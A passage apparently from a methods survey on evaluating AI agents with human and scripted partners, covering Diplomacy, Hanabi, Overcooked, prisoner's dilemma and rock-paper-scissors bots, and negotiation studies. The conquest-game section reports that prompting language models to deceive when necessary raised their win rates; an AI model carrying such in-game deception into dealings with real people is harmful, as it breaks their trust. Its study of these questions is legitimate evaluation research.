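where *u* is the expected score, τ is an imitation of human play, and the last factor measures how far the policy π departs from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing. Once the search has settled, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time, and a rare alternative would score 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, the player still chooses the familiar order about 77% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it almost always chooses the alternative. If two orders are equally good, only τ matters, so the player follows human custom. That is how the penalty deals with equilibrium selection. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of λ values and itself plays with a very low one, so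 it looks for strong replies to people who mostly follow custom but avoid the worst blunders.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one program played with six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by result, to discourage collusion. Each program played 50 games. The researchers had also measured the programs' scores in games where the other players were a mixed group of programs that all used human data.

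| Program | Among programs | With six people |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| **Diplodocus-High** | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| **BRBot** | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| **DORA** | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. BRBot had learned the best reply to an imitation of human play. Apart from the near-tie at the top, the programs ranked in the same order with people as with the stand-ins, and their scores were close too. This is the best evidence from Diplomacy that a varied group of human stand-ins can predict results with people. It is still coarse, because 50 games per program were enough to identify a poor partner but not to rank the good ones. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, but its 4-point lead over BRBot is less than one.

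The 1.1% and 3.2% results should also be read alongside DORA's 13%. DORA learned entirely from playing its own copies, yet it did about as well as an average participant and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. Its incompatibility with people therefore lowered its score far less than its incompatibility with another run of itself.

Three expert players then reviewed games from all four programs without knowing which was which. One said that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness", since it attacked neighbours and then played as if they would act in their own best interest. The experts agreed that DORA was weak but disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another very weak. An evaluator who relies on one expert's reading to describe a system's conduct should expect other experts to disagree this much.

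### Hanabi with human partners

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack for each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and a third failed play ends the game. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content, which makes the game a severe test of shared conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of different learning programs scored only slightly above zero.

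*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get the lever's value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and one is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but two separately trained programs match only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11. Strangers do better choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both identify, but self-play would never choose it because it lowers the self-play score.

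Their training method, Other-Play, makes such a choice pay. It pairs a program with copies of itself that see the game under random relabelling:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J\big(\pi, \phi(\pi)\big)$$

Here *J* is the average shared score, and φ swaps things that the rules treat alike, which in Hanabi are the colours. A private code such as "a red hint means play your newest card" stops working when the copy sees red as blue. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with each of four methods and tested every pairing within each method.

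| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With an extra task, judging whether cards are playable** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.5 to 22. The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a published self-play program. Two people played each deck, one with each program. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The Other-Play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

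The self-play program had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play. The cross-play score offers limited reassurance because the partners were programs that differed only in their random starting point. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, but their own result shows why it isn't sufficient.

How much a system's performance drops also depends on which people it plays with. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which tested small groups, programs trained partly on records of human play tended to work better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with other experts. One likely reason is that the records came from a website where few experts play, so the programs had learned the conventions of a different population.

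### Measuring what hints convey

A final score doesn't show whether two players understood each other. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. Before each play, they calculate the probability that it will fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If eight equally likely possibilities remain for a card and three of them are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It tends to zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

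Pairs of people on a Hanabi website failed in 5.3% of plays, 26 percentage points below the 31.4% that the literal calculation predicted. When people played with programs, the gap was 16 points overall. It was 24 points with Full, a program that reasons about intentions, and 6 with Outer, which doesn't. People's plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer, and the difference also appeared among participants who had played with both.

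The gap was −0.6 points among pairs of rule-based programs. The literal risk of failure was zero in more than four fifths of their plays, so they rarely relied on implied meaning. A test with such partners can't show whether a system understands what a person's hint implies.

The most informative plays are of cards that no hint had pointed to. When people played with another person, 22% of these plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 69%. When they played with programs, 84% failed, compared with a prediction of 72%. People may have been reading meaning into the programs' silence that wasn't there, though this measure alone can't establish that. A large gap between the predicted and actual failure rates also doesn't mean that a system shares human conventions. Programs trained with Off-Belief Learning, which adds layers of interpretation in stages, scored 22 points when playing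 with copies of themselves.

Whether programs score higher with people or with other programs can depend on how a lost game is scored. Fukushima and colleagues found that if a third failed play reduces the score to zero, people paired with programs averaged 7.2 points and pairs of programs averaged 10.7. If players keep the points they had, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7. Hu and colleagues let players keep their points. Had a third failure reduced the score to zero, their self-play program would have scored much lower with people, because 85% of its games with them ended that way, compared with 45% for the Other-Play program.

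How much people like a partner is a separate outcome from how well it scores. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a Hanabi program's self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors of how much people liked playing with it, and even the score the person and program achieved together was only a weak predictor. An evaluator who wants to claim that people would choose a system as a partner therefore has to ask people about their preferences.

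### *Overcooked*: failures, and a success without human data

Carroll and colleagues tested their programs with 60 people in five kitchens. The program trained with an imitation of human play did best in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two, even though one rival had trained in a group of programs, not just with copies of itself.

In a kitchen with two cooking pots, the self-play programs used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. But in a cramped kitchen, people learned that the program always carried soup by the same route, and they kept out of its way. A fixed stand-in for people can exaggerate a program's failures as well as hide them. The self-play programs looked worse with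 the imitation of human play than with real people, probably because the imitation could not learn during a game.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a program can learn to work with people without human data. They trained 32 self-play programs that differed only in their random starting point and saved each at three stages: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. They then trained a new program to play as well as it could with all 96 saved partners, which no longer changed. Since no single convention worked with all of them, the new program had to respond to what its partner was doing.

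The researchers tested this method, Fictitious Co-Play, with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a range of programs. It had the highest average score, ahead of a program trained with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. Tests with three kinds of program had predicted its lead. When the less-trained partners were left out of its training, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups a game with a program imitating a human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

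The saved stages were useful training partners, but they are not models of human skill levels. A program saved at half its final reward is chosen for its middling score, and its mistakes need not resemble a beginner's. Finished self-play programs don't act like skilled people either. People divided their cooking almost evenly between two pots, whereas the self-play programs strongly preferred one. People also spent most of each game standing still, which self-play programs rarely encounter in training. An evaluator can use early saved stages to test whether a system copes with weak partners, but claims about beginners require tests with human beginners.

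The comparison also somewhat favored the method, because the rival program trained with an imitation of human players built from very little data. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games between people for each kitchen and used half of that data to build the imitation. More recordings might have changed the ranking, and they suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

### Why some methods work without human data

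Fictitious Co-Play and Other-Play both prevent agents from gaining reward through private conventions during training. Fictitious Co-Play trains the agent with partners that have different habits, while Other-Play scrambles the labels that a private code depends on. The agent instead learns behaviour that a stranger can follow or that adjusts to the stranger. This helps a lot in *Overcooked*, because each player can see where the other is walking and which pot is filling up.

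Other-Play helps less when the signals themselves are arbitrary. One Other-Play program learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a private code that still works however the colours are swapped. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of programs together in Hanabi, but did not reach high cross-play scores. In the three-player game, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play programs scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program that imitates human players. Language is the extreme case because, as Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) point out, programs left to invent their own way of talking would almost certainly not arrive at English.

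Extra players are not a problem in themselves either. The same paper notes that self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where players compete much more than they cooperate. An evaluator should ask how much of the score depends on matching someone else's choice, because a convention that does not carry over can ruin that part of the score.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models learn English and many human customs from human text, but they may still be poor at working out what a particular group expects. The 2024 Concordia Contest tested this with text-based social situations such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that built agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B,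 without knowing the final situations or partners.

The contest varied whether the tested agent was in the majority. In "resident" games most players were copies of the agent, and in "visitor" games the agent joined a group that had its own way of behaving, the same contrast as between six DORAs and one. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in each situation) to 1 (the highest), agents averaged 0.426, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. They did worse in situations that called for persuasion or following conventions. Several teams reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the practice situations, a sign that the agents were overfitted to familiar partners.

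The model is small and now old, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems. They are no evidence about how people would have responded, because all the partners were programs. The design is still useful, since an evaluator can keep the final partners hidden, as Smith and colleagues did, with any model.

In a more recent study that included people, *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game for four players. Each player holds territories on a map and has a secret objective, and only one can win. Players can negotiate privately and send each other troops, but nothing enforces their agreements. Forty people from a university played 82 games in total, with three language models as opponents in each game. The researchers then replayed the 82 starting positions with a model in the person's seat, and compared people with the average over six models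 and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| Measure | People | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| **Negotiations ending in a deal** | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| **Deals accepted without a counteroffer** | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| **Promises of troops per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Agreements kept** | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

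A model with a human-like win rate is not necessarily a good proxy for human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did but negotiated quite differently. It closed nearly every deal and promised troops about eight times as often. The paper gives the figure for people's deals as 73.5% in its introduction and 83.5% in its results section.

According to the abstract, people are significantly less reliable partners than language models. The table supports this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the difference between people and the six-model average could easily be due to chance. The 40 students and staff in this study were also playing with models, and they might have kept more or fewer promises with friends.

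O'Neill and colleagues used the differences to improve the models. Prompts to bargain harder or to seek more support each raised the win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and a prompt to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. The opponents in these games were all models, which accept most offers. People make more counteroffers and promise far less help, so the gains may shrink or become losses against them. The games with a human participant can't settle this, because each model in them faced two other models and only one person.

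## Choosing scripted opponents and reading the results

The opponents in that conquest game were language models, so nobody could work out in advance how they would answer an offer. With a scripted opponent, the evaluator writes the rule and can calculate the best reply before play begins.

When the best reply to a scripted opponent is known, a system's score can be compared with what that reply would earn. One of the 15 bots in the rock-paper-scissors study by Wang and colleagues copies the player's previous move 90% of the time, so a player who always picks the move that beats their own previous one will win about 90% of rounds. A system that wins 60% against this bot has found only part of the pattern. A 60% win rate against another language model is harder to interpret because the best possible win rate is unknown.

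### The usual scripts for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and see each other's past moves, so defecting now can lead the other player to stop cooperating later. In most of the studies below, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0.

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Against grim trigger, a script that never cooperates again after a defection, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points, and one who always defects expects

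$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating scores higher than defecting when δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9, cooperating totals 30 and defecting totals 14, while at δ = 0.25 the totals are 4 and 5.3. Against tit-for-tat, δ has to be above two thirds for cooperation to score highest, because a player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating.

| Script | Rule | Best reply in a long game | What play against it can reveal |
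|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Cooperate | Whether the system restores cooperation after a quarrel |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects | Cooperate | Whether the system tries out defection when it can't repair the damage |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Cooperates first, repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3, changes it after 1 or 0 | Defect, by a small margin | Whether the system finds and uses a weakness |
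| **Random** | Cooperates half the time, whatever happens | Defect | Whether the system notices that its own moves have no effect |

The third row is easy to misread, because a system that always defects against win-stay-lose-shift has made no mistake. It scores 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, its running total never falls below what mutual cooperation would give. Against the random script, always cooperating averages 1.5 points a round, half the 3 points that always defecting averages.

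Many studies add two even simpler scripts, always-cooperate and always-defect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models against four scripts: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and random. Each condition had 30 ten-round runs, and games between matched copies of the same model were a separate condition.

Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all cooperate until someone defects, so a system that never defects first sees the same unbroken cooperation from all four. Four perfect cooperation rates in a results table are then effectively the result of a single test. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimated, after each sentence of a model's written reasoning, how strongly the model took its opponent for an unconditional cooperator and how likely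 it was to defect. The model can only test this belief by defecting, and if the opponent is grim trigger, that one defection ends cooperation for good.

### The coverage problem

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two systems that both start by cooperating. The forgiving one answers each defection with one defection of its own, and the unforgiving one defects in every round after its opponent's first defection. The evaluator runs 20-round games against five scripts. A person then plays each system, defects by mistake in round 5, cooperates in rounds 6 and 7 to make amends, and then copies the system's previous move for the rest of the game.

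| Opponent | Forgiving system | Unforgiving system |
|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 60 | 60 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 60 |
| **Grim trigger** | 60 | 60 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | 60 | 60 |
| **Always-defect** | 19 | 19 |
| **Person who slips once and makes amends** | 59 | 35 |

Running more games against the five scripts would not help, because the two systems make exactly the same moves in all of them. In general, let *R*(*S*) be the set of situations that can arise when a system plays the scripts in a set *S*. If two policies π and π′ choose the same way in every situation in *R*(*S*), then

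$$J(\pi,s) = J(\pi',s) \quad \text{for every script } s \text{ in } S$$

while *J*(π, *H*) and *J*(π′, *H*) can be far apart. Extra runs make each score more precise, but they add no new situations.

Adding the random script would separate these two systems within a few rounds, since it often returns to cooperation after defecting. But the random script is a poor way to produce particular situations. Only one in 2,048 of its games opens with ten rounds of cooperation and then a defection, so it would rarely reveal that a system forgives old partners but not new ones.

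A script that only makes moves cannot reveal differences in how systems respond to words. Suppose two systems both play tit-for-tat, but one also resumes cooperation when its partner explains that a defection was a mistake. Their games against silent scripts will be identical, however many the evaluator runs. People talk when they can. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had 234 people play the repeated game with GPT-5.2 or another person, and compared play with and without conversation.

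Language models differ in how they respond to a single defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, reports that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after its partner defected once, even if the partner then cooperated. A test whose scripted opponents never defect first would not have revealed this behavior.

One alternative is to write the history of the game directly into the prompt. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, gave small open models every possible record of three rounds and asked for a fourth move. Each round has four possible results, so there are 4³ = 64 records. This covers every sequence of moves, including those no script would produce, but ten rounds would require more than a million records. Some records also show the model making moves it would never choose, so its answers to those records may be weak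 evidence of how it normally plays.

### One habit against two bots

A comparison between models and people can reverse when the script changes. In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) built two bots to test whether people could detect and counter a simple habit. A player "upgrades" by switching to the move that beats the one they just played, and "downgrades" by switching to the move that loses to it. The win-stay bot repeats its move after a win and upgrades after a loss. The lose-stay bot downgrades after a win and repeats its move after a loss. Each bot follows its rule 80% of the time and moves at random after a tie.

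Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six language models play against the same bots and compared their results with those of the people in the earlier experiment. The figures are average wins minus losses.

| Player | Against the win-stay bot | Against the lose-stay bot |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | +2.01 | +6.42 |
| **Average of six models** | +4.50 | −6.44 |
| **GPT-4o** | +12.33 | −6.33 |
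| **DeepSeek-R1** | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| **Claude 3.7** | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| **o1** | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| **Claude 3.5** | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | −3.67 | −5.67 |

An evaluator who used only the win-stay bot would report that models exploit patterns better than people do, but using only the lose-stay bot would lead to the opposite conclusion. The ranking of the models also changes, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 doing best against the win-stay bot and worst against the lose-stay bot.

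The bots' rules may explain this. Zheng and colleagues found that many models usually downgraded after a loss, and that this habit hardly changed with the opponent. Downgrading is the best reply after a loss to the win-stay bot, where it wins 80% of the time, but the worst after a loss to the lose-stay bot, where it loses 80% of the time and each loss triggers the habit again. The same habit can therefore produce both a good score and a very bad one, so the +4.50 is weak evidence that the models understood their opponent.

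People adapted more, but in a limited way. They repeated winning moves much more often against the lose-stay bot, where repeating is the best reply after a win. Zhang and colleagues found that people had trouble choosing between upgrading and downgrading. Every best reply to the win-stay bot requires that choice, which probably explains why people did worse against it.

The average over both bots depends on how often the evaluator uses each. With equal use, people average about +4.2 and the models about −1.0. The models would average higher than people only if the win-stay bot supplied more than 84% of the games. Either average is a poor measure of how well the models could have done, because a player who knew a bot's rule would finish about 30 wins ahead of it over 50 rounds.

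Each model played each bot only three times, for 50 rounds a game. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for much of the −6.44, though the other five models still average −3.67. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the reversal is better evidence about scripted opponents than about current systems.

### A graded set of bots

In a 2026 study that shows how much the models have changed, Wang and colleagues had each model play every bot 20 times. They graded the difficulty of the seven fixed-rule bots by how much of the history each rule uses. The two medium-difficulty bots choose their next move from the result of the last round, as the win-stay and lose-stay bots do. People and the open model GPT OSS 120B won at close to chance against both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 did clearly better.

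Using opponents of graded difficulty shows where the test can distinguish players. Against the most complex fixed rule, everyone won at about the rate of random play, so those results couldn't be used to rank players. Against the simpler rules, the three stronger models found the pattern sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. A 50-round game would therefore have exaggerated the models' lead, while scoring only the last 50 of the 300 rounds would have almost hidden it. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on, possibly because it couldn't make good use of a long history.

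Against the two hardest of the eight bots that predict the player's moves, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than they would have by playing at random, so the bots were exploiting them. The other three models won slightly more often than they would have at random. People knew that each bot's strategy was fixed, but the models' prompt did not include this information. If anything, this difference should have helped the people.

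### Large tournaments and mid-game switches

A long list of scripts doesn't guarantee good coverage. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of them. But a system that never defects first will play the same game against every one of the 240 that also never defects first.

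The more useful part of the study changed the opponent's strategy during the game. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. A switch like this shows whether a model keeps tracking its opponent or settles on an early impression, which an unchanging script can't do.

The comparison with people is much less reliable, because it involved only ten participants and the paper contradicts itself about the result. In its table, the models adapt in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. According to the conclusion, people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models. The table also lists an average of 4.25 points a round for a player who cooperates 81.4% of the time. That is impossible, because a defection earns at most 5 points and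 cooperation at most 3, which limits the average to 3.37. The design is still worth reusing, but the numbers are too unreliable to rely on.

### What "ruthless" and "cooperative" rest on

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, six of which mixed language models with ten scripts. Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weaker ones lost them. The researchers told the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability that the game would end after each round. The paper describes Google's models as strategically ruthless and OpenAI's as highly cooperative.

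The table gives the share of cooperative moves in the five tournaments with the newer models.

| Tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10% chance of ending** | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **25% chance of ending** | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **75% chance of ending** | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| **10%, with random players repeatedly added** | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| **10%, mostly language models** | 92.5% | 95.7% |

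In four of the five rows, both models cooperated most of the time. They differed most in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, where δ is 0.25 and defection is the better reply even to grim trigger. Gemini's play there is equally consistent with a ruthless character and with a correct calculation of how to meet the stated goal. Its opponents also changed during the tournament, and by the last phase 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini and the other eight were a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

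The 95.7% for GPT-4o mini in the same tournament comes from 194 decisions, because selection had removed all its copies by the third phase. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so most of those decisions were opening moves. Gemini came to make up more than two thirds of the population and GPT-4o mini disappeared, yet they averaged almost the same score, 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. Survival in such a tournament depends heavily on the selection rule and the other players.

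The models' behavior after cooperating with a partner who defected gives better support for the labels. In the tournaments with scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated again in at most 11% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 15% to 23%, so even the "cooperative" model retaliated most of the time. Against other language models, GPT-4o mini's figure rose to 47%. The researchers call Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving model, but it played only in that tournament, and they ran each of the seven tournaments once.

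*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a later and much larger study, found far lower cooperation rates for the same two models. It tested 25 models on 38 games against scripts, copies of themselves and one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 50.3%, the same order as in the tournaments. The opponents were different, and Affonso's prisoner's dilemma lasted an announced ten rounds instead of ending at random.

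Affonso interprets the results as "strategic personalities", with cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A spread that wide shows that the models differ under these conditions, but Affonso overstates one of the differences, warning that a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Defection less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%, as cooperation fell from 50.3% to 6.3%.

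### A procedure for choosing scripts

The evaluator should start with the claim being tested and list the partner's moves that could show it to be false. For a claim that a system forgives honest mistakes, these include one slip after a long peace, repeated slips, and a slip followed by an apology. Each move needs a script that makes it. Some of the less common scripts used by Payne and Alloui-Cros are useful here. Prober defects in round 2 to see how the other player reacts, and Gradual punishes longer after each new defection but then cooperates twice as a peace offering. A script can also send a prewritten apology, although it can't answer questions about it.

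Before testing any model, the evaluator should run simple policies, such as the forgiving and unforgiving systems above, against the set of scripted opponents. This takes almost no effort. If two policies produce identical games but the claim depends on telling them apart, the set needs another script.

A script can also include noise, meaning that it sometimes makes the wrong move. If it does so 5% of the time, about 64% of 20-round games will contain at least one slip. It is worth testing with both fixed and random slips, because fixed ones make games easier to compare and random ones stop a system from relying on the timing. Noise also makes play harder to classify. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained programs, with and without 5% noise, to sort models' play into always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. A grim-trigger player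 would have been mislabelled as one of these four.

Evaluations need at least three settings for the horizon, meaning how long the game lasts and what the system is told about its end: a random end that is probably far off, a random end that is probably near, and an announced last round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, compared with 10% to 20% for people in earlier experiments. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

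The wording of a game's length also affects how often models cooperate. A game that continues with probability zero is the same as a one-round game, and people cooperated about equally in both, at 9% and 10%. When the six models tested by Zheng and colleagues played each other, they cooperated 33% of the time under the probability-zero wording and 16% under the one-round wording. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 100% and 37.5%.

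Some scripts should stay hidden until the final test, as the last partners did in the Concordia contest, because anyone who adjusts a prompt while watching the results will fit it to the visible scripts. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of tit-for-tat, so the hidden scripts should include unfamiliar rules, such as forgiving every second defection, and at least one script that switches strategy partway through.

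Every condition also needs repeated runs. Chojnacki found that with the same prompt and an opponent that always cooperated, the model Mixtral defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others. Total scores can also mislead when games end at random, because some matches last longer than others. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7 points in 20 matches against win-stay-lose-shift. Full cooperation should earn only about 29, so those matches must have run unusually long. Points per round would have been a fairer measure.

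The evaluator should report the results for each script separately, along with the score of the best reply and the number of games. To describe conduct, the evaluator should give the system's rate of cooperation after each possible result of the previous round and the number of times each result occurred. Readers can then see, for example, that a forgiveness rate is based on only six decisions because the partner defected only six times. An average over scripts is useful only if the evaluator can defend the weights, for example with records of how often people make each kind of move.

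## Negotiation: results against programs, models and people compared

Scripts are much harder to write for a negotiation than for the prisoner's dilemma, because a negotiator may have to choose among hundreds of possible contracts and decide how fast to concede and when to walk away. Researchers can instead ask many people to write programs that bargain for them, and use the whole collection as opponents. *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators using Peer Designed Agents* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) tested whether these peer-designed agents could replace people in an evaluation.

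### Fifty programs and three hundred people

Using programs people write as stand-ins for them comes from the "strategy method" in experimental economics, where participants state in advance what they would do in every situation. A program can do this for games with too many situations to list. Lin and colleagues had students write more than 50 programs and compared them with more than 300 human negotiators. The negotiators were current or former computer science students, so they probably resembled the programmers, which makes this a favourable test of the method.

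In one exercise, an employer and a job candidate negotiated five terms of a contract, with 1,296 possible agreements. In another, England and Zimbabwe negotiated four terms of a tobacco treaty. Both sides lost points for delay in the job talks, but in the treaty talks delay helped England and hurt Zimbabwe. Two programs written by researchers, KBAgent and QOAgent, played every role against the student programs and against people. The last two columns of the table show the scores of ordinary players in the same roles.

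| Role | KBAgent with programs | KBAgent with people | QOAgent with programs | QOAgent with people | Programs with each other | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | 437.7 | 472.8 | 466.1 | 417.4 | 368.2 | 423.8 |
| **Job candidate** | 415.8 | 482.7 | 396.8 | 397.8 | 355.1 | 328.9 |
| **England** | 720.0 | 620.5 | 663.4 | 384.9 | 251.8 | 314.4 |
| **Zimbabwe** | −14.5 | 181.8 | −36.5 | 35.3 | −83.7 | −160.0 |

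A third exercise, Colored Trails, is a board game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to reach a goal square, and may break their promises. A third expert negotiator, PURB, played three roles in it.

Lin and colleagues first asked whether an expert negotiator scores higher than an ordinary player would in the same role. In ten of the 11 such comparisons across the three exercises, tests with programs led to the same conclusion as tests with people. The exception was QOAgent as employer, which beat the programs' average by 98 points but fell 6 points short of the people's average.

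Guessing that the expert negotiator always wins would have been right nine times out of 11, only one fewer than the student programs. The extra correct result was for the Colored Trails player who can't reach the goal without the other player's chips. In that role, PURB scored lower than ordinary players, both among programs (35 points to 45) and among people (82 to 97).

Reproducing the order of the two negotiators is a harder test of programs as proxies. With people, KBAgent scored higher than QOAgent in all four roles. With programs, it scored higher in three, but as employer it trailed by 28 points, whereas it led by 55 with people. The order reversed because KBAgent's score as employer was 35 points lower with programs than with people, while QOAgent's was 49 points higher. Together, these differences moved the comparison by 84 points, three times QOAgent's lead with programs. Even in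 the other three roles, KBAgent's lead was four to seven times as large with people as with programs.

The agents' absolute scores with programs were a poor guide to their scores with people. As Zimbabwe, KBAgent averaged −14.5 points with programs and 181.8 with people. Adding a constant would not have corrected this, because both agents scored lower with people than with programs when they played England. QOAgent's two scores as job candidate were only a point apart, but an evaluator who had only the results with programs could not have known that this role's score was the reliable one.

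### Selfish offers

The study also measured how negotiators behaved. An offer counted as generous if it gave the other side more than the negotiator's previous offer did, and as selfish if it raised the negotiator's own score while lowering the other side's.

| Negotiator | Generous offers, with programs | Generous offers, with people | Selfish offers, with programs | Selfish offers, with people |
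|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KBAgent** | 88% | 88% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| **QOAgent** | 71% | 85% | 22.8% | 11.3% |

KBAgent was, on average, equally generous to programs and people, as the abstract says of both negotiators, but QOAgent made selfish offers twice as often with programs as with people. QOAgent was the more selfish of the two with both kinds of partner, so an evaluator who used only programs could have ranked the negotiators correctly but would have badly overstated how selfish QOAgent is with people.

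Lin and colleagues draw only a "qualitative (not quantitative)" conclusion, that a negotiator which outscores the programs will also outscore people. Their table suggests that this is usually true, but not always. They recommend testing against the programs first and people afterwards, and their results support this. Student programs can be reused after every revision of the negotiator and do not learn from earlier games. But when two negotiators score as closely as these did in the employer role, a first round against programs could eliminate the better one.

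The programs may also differ consistently from people. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier Colored Trails experiment in which people were more helpful than the programs they had written themselves. PURB also scored higher with people than with programs in all three of its roles.

### More deals, but not better ones

A negotiation score combines how often the talks end in a deal with how good the deals are. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) measured deal frequency and quality before and after self-play training. They used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each player has private point values for the items. The players exchange messages and then submit separate claims, and both score zero if the claims don't match.

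Let *X* be the value of the first player's items to that player, and *Y* the value of the second player's items to the second. The first player's score is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

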